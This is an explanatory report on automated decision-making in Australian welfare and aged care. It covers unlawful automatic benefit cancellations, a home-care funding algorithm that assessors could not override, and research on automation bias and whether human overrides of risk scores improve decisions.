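In April 2022 the Australian parliament gave officials a choice about whether to cancel a job seeker's payment, but nobody updated the government's software, which unlawfully went on cancelling payments automatically for more than two years. In November 2025 the government began using a computer tool to set how much home care older people could get. The tool applied rules that gave assessors no choice, and the government told them not to change the level it set, even if they thought it was wrong.

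### From a missed appointment to a cancelled payment

Australians on unemployment payments have to do tasks in return, such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. The government pays private companies to help them find work, and these companies set most of the tasks. Since 2018, the Targeted Compliance Framework, a set of rules applied mostly by a large computer system, has determined what happens to people who miss a task.

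The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes the stages. A person who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit. After three demerits, the company interviews them to check that they can meet their requirements. After five, Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, makes its own assessment. People it considers capable enter the "Penalty Zone", where they lose one week's payment for a first failure and two weeks' for a second. A third failure cancels the payment, and the person has to wait four weeks and apply again.

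A person on the lowest standard rate, $715.10 a fortnight, misses $1,430.20 over four weeks without payment. The Ombudsman cites research that puts the poverty line for a single adult at $978 a fortnight, so few people on this payment are likely to have savings to live on.

Before each penalty, a Services Australia official looked into whether the person had a "reasonable excuse". The official, not the software, applied this evaluative standard. If the official accepted the excuse, the payment continued. If not, the official recorded a failure in the computer system. Recording a third failure in the Penalty Zone made the system cancel the payment immediately.

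### When "must" became "may"

Section 42AF(2) of the *Social Security (Administration) Act 1999* gives the power to cancel when a person has persistently failed to meet their obligations and has not shown a reasonable excuse. Before April 2022, the wording was that "the Secretary must, in accordance with that instrument, determine" the penalty. The amended wording is "the Secretary may determine". The secretary is the head of the employment department, and Services Australia's officials used the power by delegation.

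| Question after a third failure | What settled it in practice | Kind of step before April 2022 | Kind of step afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the person persistently missed obligations? | The record of failures | Mostly deterministic | Mostly deterministic |
| Did they have a reasonable excuse? | An official | Discretion point | Discretion point |
| If not, should the payment end? | The software | Deterministic step | Discretion point |

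The government's explanatory memorandum for the amendment gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. Under the new wording, an official who thought four weeks without money was far too harsh could decide not to stop the payment, even if the person had no excuse for missing the morning. According to the memorandum, officials could do this if a penalty would have no practical effect or was "otherwise not the appropriate response".

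The software had applied the old law correctly, since that law required the payment to end once an official rejected the excuse. After the amendment, the program should have stopped at that step and returned the case to the official. The official already had the case open, so the fix might have needed only one more question on the screen and a box for the reasons.

The extra work would also have been small. The system cancelled 964 people's payments in this way between April 2022 and July 2024, or about 36 a month across the country. The figure of 9,642 in some accounts is 964 with a footnote number attached. Another 45 people lost their payments automatically under section 42AM after the department had paused cancellations under section 42AF(2).

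The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the cancellations under section 42AF(2) were unlawful because the software didn't allow for the new discretion and officials didn't exercise it. This conclusion isn't a court ruling, and the government had one possible defence. Under section 6A of the same Act, a deeming provision, a program's decision can count as the secretary's, so the department might have argued that the program had exercised the discretion by always choosing to cancel. But the program's rule dated from 2018, four years before Parliament created the discretion, so nobody could have written the rule as a way of exercising it.

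It is unclear how many of the 964 would have kept their payments if an official had considered whether to cancel them. Everyone in the group had failed repeatedly and had already had an excuse rejected, so officials might well have cancelled many of the payments anyway. But people who had missed a morning appointment and come in the same afternoon had a good argument that they never got to make.

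### Why the checks missed the change

The employment department didn't expect the amendment to change anything. It told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that the aim was to "better reflect existing practice and procedures". One existing practice was to restore a payment immediately if an official accepted an excuse soon after the cancellation, and "may" fit this practice better than "must". But the new wording was much broader than that purpose required, because it set no limits on when an official could decide against cancelling.

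The department's policy team thought the lawyers knew that software carried out the cancellations, while the lawyers thought the policy team understood what the new wording meant. Nobody considered the legal effect of the discretion on the automatic cancellations. The department later explained that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions".

Services Australia nearly caught the problem. When it saw a draft of the bill in April 2021, it asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and told the department that it was "critically important" to meet. The two agencies met within days. The department then repeated by email that it expected no changes to policy or process, and added that it understood Services Australia had found no effects on its own work. The government introduced the bill a month later. Services Australia could not show the Ombudsman any record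 of how it had settled its question about "must".

After the amendment took effect, the agencies' checks tested the wrong things. The department tested whether its software matched its business rules, but nobody had revised those rules to fit the new law. Other reviews checked whether demerits and assessments were correct. Services Australia had a quality system for finding decisions that legislation didn't support, but its staff believed that automatic cancellation was lawful, so these cases looked normal to them.

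A tester who started from the Act would have had a better chance of finding the error. The Ombudsman's guide to automation recommends testing from the first level of legislative rules and repeating the tests whenever the system changes. That advice would not have prompted a retest in this case, because the system hadn't changed. Agencies also need to repeat the tests whenever the law changes.

### Ten months before the pause

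In September 2023, outside lawyers who were advising the department on another matter noticed the problem. The department took almost six weeks to formally request advice about it and received a draft in March 2024. On 4 July 2024, almost ten months after the first warning, the secretary paused cancellations under section 42AF(2). At the average rate of cancellation, about 350 people would have lost their payments during those ten months.

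The Commonwealth Ombudsman wasn't sure that the department should have stopped in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk, but thought the draft advice in March was enough to act on. One can argue for stopping in September, because a pause would have meant continuing to pay about three dozen more people each month, and the department could have ended it if the lawyers turned out to be wrong. By carrying on, the department left job seekers to bear the risk of its mistake.

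Parliament had included a safeguard in the 2022 Act, which required the secretary to make a "Digital Protections Framework" covering matters such as natural justice, transparency, privacy and freedom from bias. The department drafted one, but put it off after the Robodebt Royal Commission so that it would be consistent with the government's planned framework for all automated decisions. More than three years after Parliament imposed the duty, the secretary still had not made the Digital Protections Framework. The Ombudsman pointed out that the secretary could have made it and revised it later.

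The missing safeguard might not have prevented the cancellations. According to the department, its draft mainly put existing protections into law, and those protections had missed the error. A framework would have helped only if it had required someone to compare the software with the Act.

The system had faults beyond the cancellations. In April 2020 the department's IT staff found an error that had kept an estimated 1,165 people in the Penalty Zone for too long. The consultancy Deloitte reviewed the software for the department and found in June 2025 that it had become increasingly unstable and that its logic did not match the law or the policy. Deloitte could give no assurance about the software's decisions.

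The Ombudsman recommended that the department keep the pause on cancellations under section 42AF(2) until it had corrected the errors and had systems that would comply with the law. Both agencies accepted this and the other six recommendations, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025). In August 2025 the Ombudsman expected to publish a second report later that year on whether the process leading to cancellation was fair, the private companies' role, and whether the agencies were doing enough for the people who had lost payments.

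### How answers become a level of home care

Support at Home, which pays for older Australians' home care, began on 1 November 2025. A trained assessor visits or calls the person and enters information about their health, mobility and circumstances into the Integrated Assessment Tool. If necessary, the assessor also uses one or more of 11 established clinical tests, such as those for memory or depression. One algorithm then turns the answers into a funding level, and another sets the person's priority, which affects how long they wait.

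*Aged Care Single Assessment System*, by Australia's national auditor, the ANAO, describes the tool as using a "rules-based algorithm", so the same answers should always give the same level. The eight levels are worth between $10,731 and $78,106 a year, according to *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, an expert article in the Hindustan Times. A result one level too low can cost someone between $5,300 and $20,000 in care a year.

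According to the article, the best way to design such a tool is to assess many people, see what care they need, and then check whether that care produces good results. It found no public evidence that the government had done this. Instead, experts estimated from people's answers how much support those people would need, which leaves room for disagreement. The article also objects that each of the 11 tests has an error rate and that the errors compound. Random errors can partly cancel when a formula combines several scores, but consistent errors are more serious, for instance if the tool tends to underestimate the needs of people with dementia.

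The department collected 22,002 assessments in a three-month trial that began in April 2023. It then asked Taylor Fry, a consultancy, whether the data was good enough to build a classification system. The consultancy's report is among the papers the department released with Blackwood (2026), in *Dot points on override*. The consultants mainly considered a system that would operate alongside funding assessments without directly determining funding. They thought it prudent to run such systems for a period before they affected funding. Their review did not cover whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker.

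They also found that assessors rarely used the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to. The department had more data by the time it finalised the algorithm, so this doesn't show that the final version handles memory badly. But the review gives little support for letting the algorithm make the final decision.

### Why assessors couldn't change the level

By law, an official called an assessment delegate decides the level after the assessor collects the information. Blackwood, who worked at the health department, explained in an email to a colleague that the *Aged Care Act 2024* requires this decision to follow the criteria, methods or procedures in the rules made under the Act. For home support, those rules require the delegate to use the algorithm.

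Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early guidance had promised assessors an override, but the department removed it before the tool went live. The department's November 2025 manual still let assessors use an override function to recommend certain short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care, or a permanent move to residential care. It did not allow them to use the function to move someone from home-support level 3 to level 4.

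Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, questioned whether this ban had a legal basis. A user guide cited rule 81-10 when it told assessors they couldn't override the classification, but Scarr found that the rule didn't mention overrides. That is a fair criticism of the guide. But if an Act requires officials to follow a prescribed method, they need permission to depart from it, and this rule gave none. The Ombudsman later took the view that the law gave assessors no authority to replace the result.

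Setting the level is therefore a deterministic step under the two-officials test. The discretion points come earlier, when an assessor judges how well someone manages at home and which answer describes them best. The department told assessors that their clinical judgement was critical to good results. It is critical to choosing the answers, but it plays no part in converting those answers into a level.

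This arrangement works badly for people whose needs the questions don't capture. For example, someone with motor neurone disease might still be able to walk and dress but probably need a hoist within months. If the questions concentrate on what people can do today, an assessor can answer each one accurately and the person can still get a low priority. In June 2026 the government announced a separate priority pathway for people with this disease because, as Liao reports, the tool had repeatedly underrated the urgency of their cases. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a complaint from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological illness, who was told to expect a wait of ten to eleven months despite her considerable needs.

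A separate pathway solves the problem for only one diagnosis, and people with other fast-moving illnesses would need their own exceptions.

### A jump in requests for review

Liao reports that between November 2025 and early June 2026, people requested 989 reviews of decisions made with the tool. Under the old assessment system, people made 170 requests in all of 2024–25. The monthly rate rose about tenfold, from 14 to around 140.

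The department had finished 606 of the new reviews by early June:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for in the published figures | 65 |

Reviewers are known to have affirmed or changed 224 decisions, and they changed 132 of these, or 59 per cent. Even if they affirmed all 65 of the unexplained ones, the share would be 46 per cent. That is high, but people who ask for a review usually have some reason to think the decision was wrong, so it doesn't mean that the tool misjudges half of all older people. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. At that rate, 989 requests would be about half of one per cent of a year's assessments.

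However, many people with a wrong result may never ask for a review. According to the Hindustan Times article, people often don't know how the scoring led to their level, and appealing can be cumbersome and stressful. A review also may not help some of those who do ask. If reviewers have to use the same rules, they can correct a wrong answer about someone's mobility, but they can't raise the level of a person whose answers were all correct.

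Ageing Australia, which represents aged-care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* (2026). Providers see many clients and may be good at spotting bad results, but they earn more when clients get higher levels. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool and had no obvious financial interest in the results, said she felt "fury" that the government had turned it into a prescriptive algorithm.

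### The case for a fixed result

The government's main argument, which the department made in talking points released with Blackwood's email, was that the algorithm let it allocate money consistently according to clinical need. If each assessor could change the level, two people with the same needs could get very different amounts depending on who visited them. In a programme with limited money, a generous assessor's clients would also get help at the expense of others in the queue.

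Labor senator Anita Green argued that a broad power to override the tool would "risk undermining fairness and, importantly, slowing access", according to Aged Care Insite's *Aged care wait times fall as human override debate intensifies* (2026). Waiting times had improved by 30 June 2026. Everyone in the urgent category got funding within a month, and medium-priority applicants waited five to six months instead of eight to nine. The government was also releasing tens of thousands of extra places, so these figures are weak evidence of a fixed algorithm's effect. They also can't show whether the right people were classed as urgent.

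Consistency is a benefit, but a fixed formula provides only some of it. Two assessors can still give different answers about the same person, and the algorithm will then give that person two different levels. Assessors who expect a level to be too low may also be tempted to describe the person as slightly worse than they are. This would be harder to detect than an open override, which could include written reasons for an auditor to read.

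Sam Rae, the aged care minister, said a bill to restore the override would cost "in the order of $6 to $11 billion" and add around five months to waiting times. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, called these claims unsubstantiated. The cost figures are hard to assess without knowing how many years they cover. The largest gap between levels is about $20,000 a year, so at least 300,000 people would have to move up one level to add $6 billion in a single year. Just over 390,000 people were on ongoing packages in mid-2026. The estimate would be more plausible if it covered several years or included people who had not yet received a package.

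The estimate that overrides would cost billions also implies that assessors would often think people needed more than the algorithm gave them. Either the assessors would be too generous or the algorithm was giving too little. To find out which, the government could have had independent clinicians assess a random sample of people and compared the levels they assigned with the algorithm's.

### What the Ombudsman found in October 2026

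The Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation into automated aged care assessments in April 2026. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the human rights and age discrimination commissioners supported the investigation and called for human oversight and accessible reviews. The Ombudsman's report, published on 26 October, concluded that the health department had administered the assessment system unreasonably.

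The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or count how many were wrong, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Its criticisms concerned the law, the public explanations and the department's supervision. The Ombudsman found that:

- assessors had no legal authority to replace a result they thought clinically inappropriate
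- public information did not properly explain how answers produced results, which made the tool a "technological black box"
- the department had not complied with two Robodebt Royal Commission recommendations, on explaining and auditing automated decisions
- the trials and consultations that the department cited involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

The last finding weakens the department's main evidence, the 22,000 trial assessments from 2023 and the 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it used to adjust the algorithm. These could show whether the questions were practical and what answers people tended to give, but not what would happen under the new law once nobody could correct the level.

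The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October. The Ombudsman welcomed this but wasn't yet sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results. If they can, they will be able to test the algorithm on difficult cases without waiting for the department.

UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair* reports that the department also hadn't enforced quality-control requirements in its contracts with the organisations that employ assessors, or checked that all assessors had the clinical qualifications they needed. Poor qualifications are a reason to be careful about letting assessors change levels. But assessors also enter the answers that the algorithm relies on, so removing the override doesn't protect anyone from their mistakes.

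Iain Anderson, the Ombudsman, said the department "did not, and may still not, understand key components of the legal ...", Orange City Life reported. That would help explain why early guidance promised a power that the final rules didn't give.

### The override bill and the narrower alternative

Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, introduced the *Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026*, which the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock co-sponsored. It would let qualified assessors change a result if they believed the tool had underestimated someone's needs or priority. Decision notices would have to explain how the assessor had used the tool. Anyone assessed since November 2025 could ask for a new assessment if they thought the algorithm had got their case wrong.

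The Senate passed the bill on 2 July 2026 (Australian Greens, *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026). Only Labor, the governing party, voted against it. The bill then stalled in the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority and moved to shut down debate.

On the day of the Senate vote, Rae instead promised that a delegate who thought a result was wrong would be able to refer the case to the "System Governor", the secretary of the health department, who could use discretion to change the result. Delegates could already return an assessment to the assessor if they found errors, but the algorithm would then recalculate the level from the corrected answers. In October the government announced further details of the new route, which it expected to open in January 2027 for exceptional circumstances.

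| Arrangement | Who could depart from the algorithm's result? | When? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning an assessment | Nobody, though the assessor can correct answers | The delegate finds an error | In use |
| Referral to the System Governor | The department's secretary | Exceptional circumstances | Expected in January 2027 |
| The override bill | A qualified assessor | The tool has underestimated needs or priority | Stalled in the House |
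| The Ombudsman's recommendation | The assessment delegate | The result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests | "Noted" by the department |

Referral would restore a discretion point, but only for people whose delegate thought their case exceptional. It could also be slow. If delegates referred one per cent of 200,000 assessments a year, the secretary would have 2,000 cases, or about eight every working day. Rae expected the route to help only a "small number of people", and the secretary may be able to delegate the work. But a strict limit on referrals would leave out people in fairly ordinary circumstances whose level was still wrong. The Ombudsman doubted that the plan announced in July would be enough.

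The override bill has the opposite weakness. It mainly addresses results that are too low, so overrides would tend to increase costs, and nothing would balance a generous assessor's decisions. The Ombudsman's version looks better on this point because a delegate would review the assessor's work and could change the result only on one of two stated grounds. Someone would still need to check whether different delegates applied those grounds consistently.

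A Senate committee had been examining Support at Home since November 2025. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) listed flaws in the tool among several problems that were often hastening older people's decline. Others included long waits and the structure of co-payments, so an override would fix only some of the programme's problems.

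The Senate Community Affairs References Committee's *Support at Home Program* (2025) gives 24 November 2026 as the date the committee was due to report. The committee instead issued an interim report with 19 recommendations and extended its inquiry by a year. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that the committee called for an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms. Labor's senators reserved their position until the final report. The government has also ordered an independent review of how the tool sets levels and priorities, and plans to publish the review in the first half of 2027.

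### Outdated software and a deliberate limit

In both systems, a person did the part that looked most like judgement. A Services Australia official decided whether a job seeker had a reasonable excuse, and an assessor decided how well an older person was coping. The software then used their entries to produce a result they couldn't change. Someone who checked only whether a human took part would have missed that nobody considered whether the final result suited the job seeker or the older person.

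In a legal challenge, a job seeker can argue that nobody exercised the discretion, whereas an older person, like the parents who challenged Universal Credit, would usually have to show that the rules themselves were unlawful or that the assessor had entered a wrong answer.

The two systems also need different repairs. The employment department could have complied with the 2022 amendment by changing its software and instructions, without new legislation. In aged care, adding an override option to the assessor's software would be useless until the law allowed someone to use it. The amended disability insurance law refers a case to a person if the published rules don't fit it, but an algorithm that assigns a funding level to every set of answers leaves no undecided cases to refer.

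Testing would have found the employment department's problem more easily than the health department's. The employment department could have entered an invented job seeker who missed a morning appointment without an excuse but came in that afternoon, and watched the system cancel the payment with no one reviewing the case. If the health department had entered an invented patient with a fast-moving illness and got a low priority, its testers could have marked the result correct because it matched the rules, unless a clinician told them the rules were wrong.

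## Do officials use the judgement left to them, and are decisions better for it?

Officials don't usually follow software blindly, but findings differ on whether their judgement improves the result. In one American city, most bail judges did worse than a risk score when they overrode it. In a Colorado county, child-protection workers protected children better when they combined a score with their own knowledge. Both groups could reject the software's output, but the Australian aged-care assessors could not.

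### Do people accept whatever the screen shows?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output too readily, even when other information suggests it is wrong. It can lead to errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the software raised no alert, and errors of commission, where someone follows bad advice. If the software in the invented benefit scheme labels a late claim "weak", an official who refuses the claim without opening the hospital's letter may be making an error of commission.

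Selective adherence means following advice when it fits what one already believes and discounting it otherwise. An official who thinks young people are careless might accept the label "weak" on a young person's claim but read the whole file when a pensioner's claim has the same label.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran experiments in the Netherlands in which participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. But they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether an algorithm or an expert had made it.

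When the researchers repeated the test with civil servants, they again found no automation bias, and the selective adherence disappeared. The civil servants took part soon after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which may have made them more careful. The design also can't rule out that people defer too much to both algorithms and experts. In a separate survey experiment, 124 police officers did not generally defer to an algorithm either, but seemed to favour advice that confirmed what they already thought.

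Officials at work face pressures that these experiments leave out. In June 2017, the Risk Classification Assessment, the US immigration software, stopped recommending release. Officers then became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who decided to release someone. If officers had been judging each case independently, they would probably have disagreed with the software far more often after the change.

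Officials can also follow recommendations because doing so protects them. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received a recommendation in some cases but not others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that these recommendations changed decisions even when the software's risk predictions stayed the same. Albright suggests that a recommendation lets the judge share the blame for a mistake with the software. A judge may therefore follow a recommendation without overestimating the software's accuracy.

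Fear of blame can make decisions harsher too. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges' behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct before trial hardly changed.

Still, most people don't hand their decisions over completely. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites an experiment in which people changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Judges who received one risk tool's recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time. These figures don't show whether people were right to keep to their own view.

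### Can human oversight catch a computer's mistakes?

Many laws rely on a person to correct the software when it goes wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by computer, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

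Green argues that people can't reliably do what any of these policies ask. They tend to override accurate advice and accept inaccurate advice. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Explaining how an algorithm reached its answer doesn't solve the problem, because in some studies explanations made people trust wrong answers more. Overseeing an algorithm can also be harder than doing the original task, since agencies often adopt one because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its errors.

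Green also objects that human oversight makes poor software look safe and shifts the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigation, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green would make agencies justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. They could use it only after public review and approval.

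Most of this evidence is about people who check predictions, not officials who decide whether to excuse a late claim. Green's criticism applies more directly when the screen adds a recommendation such as "refuse". The official might then spend the time looking for a reason to disagree with it, instead of considering the claimant's reason independently.

One of Green's remedies also works less well at a discretion point. He says that if an algorithm ignores something relevant, the agency should add it or stop using the algorithm. A department can add a missing discharge date to its data, but it can't add every good reason a person might have for filing late.

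### What an official needs

The ombudsman for the Australian state of New South Wales advises agencies to assume that they can never fully automate a discretionary decision. The NSW Ombudsman's *What to consider when introducing or reviewing automated decision-making (ADM) systems* also lists what a person may need in order to be genuinely involved:

| What the official may need | In the invented benefit scheme |
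|---|---|
| Enough time | Time to read the file and phone the claimant |
| The source information | The hospital's letter as well as the software's summary |
| An understanding of the system | Knowing that "weak" only means the reason isn't on the menu |
| The ability to give full reasons | Explaining what part the software played |
| The ability to change the system or request changes | Asking for "house fire" to go on the menu |
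| Authority and practical ability to override | A way to accept the claim despite the label |

An agency can formally meet the last condition while failing to meet the first. Suppose an official has seven hours a day to decide 40 late claims, or about ten minutes each. If reading the letters and phoning the claimant takes 25 minutes, the official can do this for 16 claims, leaving 20 minutes for the other 24. The easiest way to finish is to accept the software's label.

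Targets can discourage overrides too, because disagreeing with the system usually takes longer than agreeing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding not harm the careers of staff whose managers measure how many cases they finish. It also recommends training people on cases where the system is known to be wrong.

Some evidence suggests that training reduces automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point with a similar sample of the American public and found the cadets less prone to it. The cadets may have differed from the public in other ways, so their training may not explain the whole gap. Older research that Green cites found that automation bias persisted even after people had training and explicit instructions to verify the system.

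Agencies also have to keep checking how officials use their judgement. The NSW Ombudsman warns of "technology complacency", in which officials gradually let a system's outputs control decisions they are supposed to make themselves. Officials can also come to rely on a system less over time. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then went back towards their old habits.

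The override rate alone is a poor guide to whether officials are using their judgement. If the software judges 98 per cent of postmarks correctly, careful and careless officials alike will rarely disagree with it. A department could find out more by adding invented files to the queue, including some whose summary omits an important letter, and seeing which officials notice the omission. The NSW Ombudsman suggests regularly setting aside a random sample of cases for people to decide without the system. The department could then compare those decisions with the ones officials make after seeing the system's output.

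### Bail judges who override a risk score

Bail decisions are good for measuring whether overrides help, because the law gives judges a narrow goal. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a city where judges must release most defendants before trial while minimising misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests. Software scores each defendant on factors such as age and previous arrests, then recommends release or detention.

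Judges can reject the recommendation for any reason. The 62 judges overrode it in 18 per cent of 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. They made a harsher decision in 12 per cent of the cases where the software recommended release, and a more lenient one in 54 per cent of the cases where it recommended detention.

A lenient judge releases riskier people than a strict one, so comparing their misconduct rates directly would be unfair. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants:

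effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate

Suppose a judge releases 80 out of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or are arrested again, a misconduct rate of 20 per cent. If the algorithm had released the 80 defendants with the lowest scores and 12 of them had done the same, the rate would have been 15 per cent. The judge's discretion would have added five percentage points to the misconduct rate.

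Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if a judge had released them. However, cases reached judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and the behaviour of the people they released shows roughly how that whole group behaves. The researchers extended the trend across judges to estimate what would have happened if everyone in the group had gone free.

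On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15 per cent. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than it and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent made overrides that were no better than random.

The two groups overrode the software about equally often and had similar years of experience, but they used extra information differently. The weaker judges gave too much weight to things that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case where someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, they gave demographic factors such as race far more importance than the better judges did. The better judges paid more attention to mental health, substance abuse and money.

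These results are a serious reason not to assume that an override improves a decision. But a court can't use them to decide which judges to trust, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise. The judges also generally made up their minds from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so someone with time to question the defendant might do better.

Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li found a similar problem among managers who could override a hiring test. Angelova and colleagues report that the managers who overrode it most often ended up with worse hires. The researchers mainly measured how long the new workers stayed in the job, so managers who valued something else, such as how well workers dealt with customers, could look worse than they were.

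### Child-protection workers who knew more than the score

When someone reports suspected child abuse to a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, software has given most calls a risk score from 1 to 20 to help with that decision. It would be unethical to give workers wrong scores on purpose, but a technical fault made some of the early scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to study whether workers noticed the errors.

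Researchers compared the score that workers saw with the correct score, which the software should have shown. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30 per cent of the others. Investigators later opened a child-welfare case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range. This suggests that the workers had recognised real problems that the displayed score did not reflect.

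Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. If the software labelled a call as highest-risk, they had to investigate it unless a supervisor agreed otherwise. They investigated 66 per cent of the calls with this label, and 57 per cent of those given it by mistake. They caught some of the errors, but the wrong label may still have sent investigators to many families. Most of the faulty scores were also close to the correct ones, so the study is weaker evidence of how workers would respond to large errors.

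De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could still hear the allegations and look up the original records, where the data was correct. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the software arrived. New staff who have always had a score might be worse at working without one.

A randomised trial in Colorado gives stronger evidence that people and software can work well together. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, followed 4,681 children reported to one county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which families to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the teams could also see a risk score based mainly on the family's history with child protection. Using the score was optional, but the teams' notes show that they looked at it in at least 73 per cent of the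 cases where it was available.

Children in the group with scores had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of harm, based on six kinds of hospital visit, fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is a small change on average and only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). But the teams protected children better without investigating more families overall.

The teams got better at choosing which children to visit when they had the score, but they investigated high-scoring children no more often than before. Investigators found an injury on about 11 per cent of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6 per cent when it didn't. The teams' notes suggest that the score left them more time to discuss what had changed in the family. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

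The score left out the new allegation, so the workers always had important information that the software lacked. They also had to follow the law where it required a particular decision. For example, they had to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child had no history and a very low score.

Grimon and Mills conclude that workers who have the score would make better decisions than the algorithm alone. The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, so they had to estimate what would have happened. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, children did slightly better when workers used the score, but the difference could have been due to chance. The evidence on fairness is somewhat stronger. If the highest scores alone had determined who was investigated, significantly more Hispanic and low-income families would have been investigated than when workers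 decided without a score, with no sign that this would have protected their children better.

One possible reason for the contrast with bail is that the Colorado workers discussed fresh information that the software lacked, while most of the bail judges seem to have given too much weight to details that predicted little. If so, leaving a decision to a person helps most when the person has relevant information and enough time to think about it. The software systems in these studies were also fairly simple scoring systems. A newer AI model that could read the allegation might reduce the workers' advantage.

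### The same case before different officials

Jaya Ramji-Nogales and two colleagues measured how much American officials differ in deciding similar asylum cases. In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5 per cent chance of winning before one judge and an 88 per cent chance before another. If both judges had decided the same 100 cases at these rates, they would have disagreed about at least 83.

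Some of this disagreement may be lawful, but asylum cases also depend on facts, such as whether someone was in danger. Reasonable differences over close cases can't easily explain a gap this large, but the figures don't show which judge followed the law more closely.

Giving officials the same recommendations doesn't necessarily make their decisions consistent. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe earlier research on bail in Kentucky, where the racial gap in detention grew after judges began to use risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often. Judges also overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was black. A supervisor who wants consistency therefore has to compare how officials respond to the recommendations, as well as the recommendations themselves.

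### When there is no outcome to check against

All the studies of overrides need an outcome that researchers can count, such as missed court dates, hospital admissions or the months a worker stays in a job. Angelova and colleagues point out that their method would be hard to apply to sentencing, because judges may pursue several aims at once. A longer sentence might prevent some crime and still be out of proportion to the offence.

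Decisions on late claims are even harder to score. If an official refuses the claimant who filed on day 41, no later event will show whether three weeks in hospital was a good enough reason. The department could count successful appeals, but a tribunal that makes the choice afresh may have weighed the same reason differently. So neither the finding that most bail judges predict badly nor the success of the Colorado teams shows how well benefits officers judge excuses.

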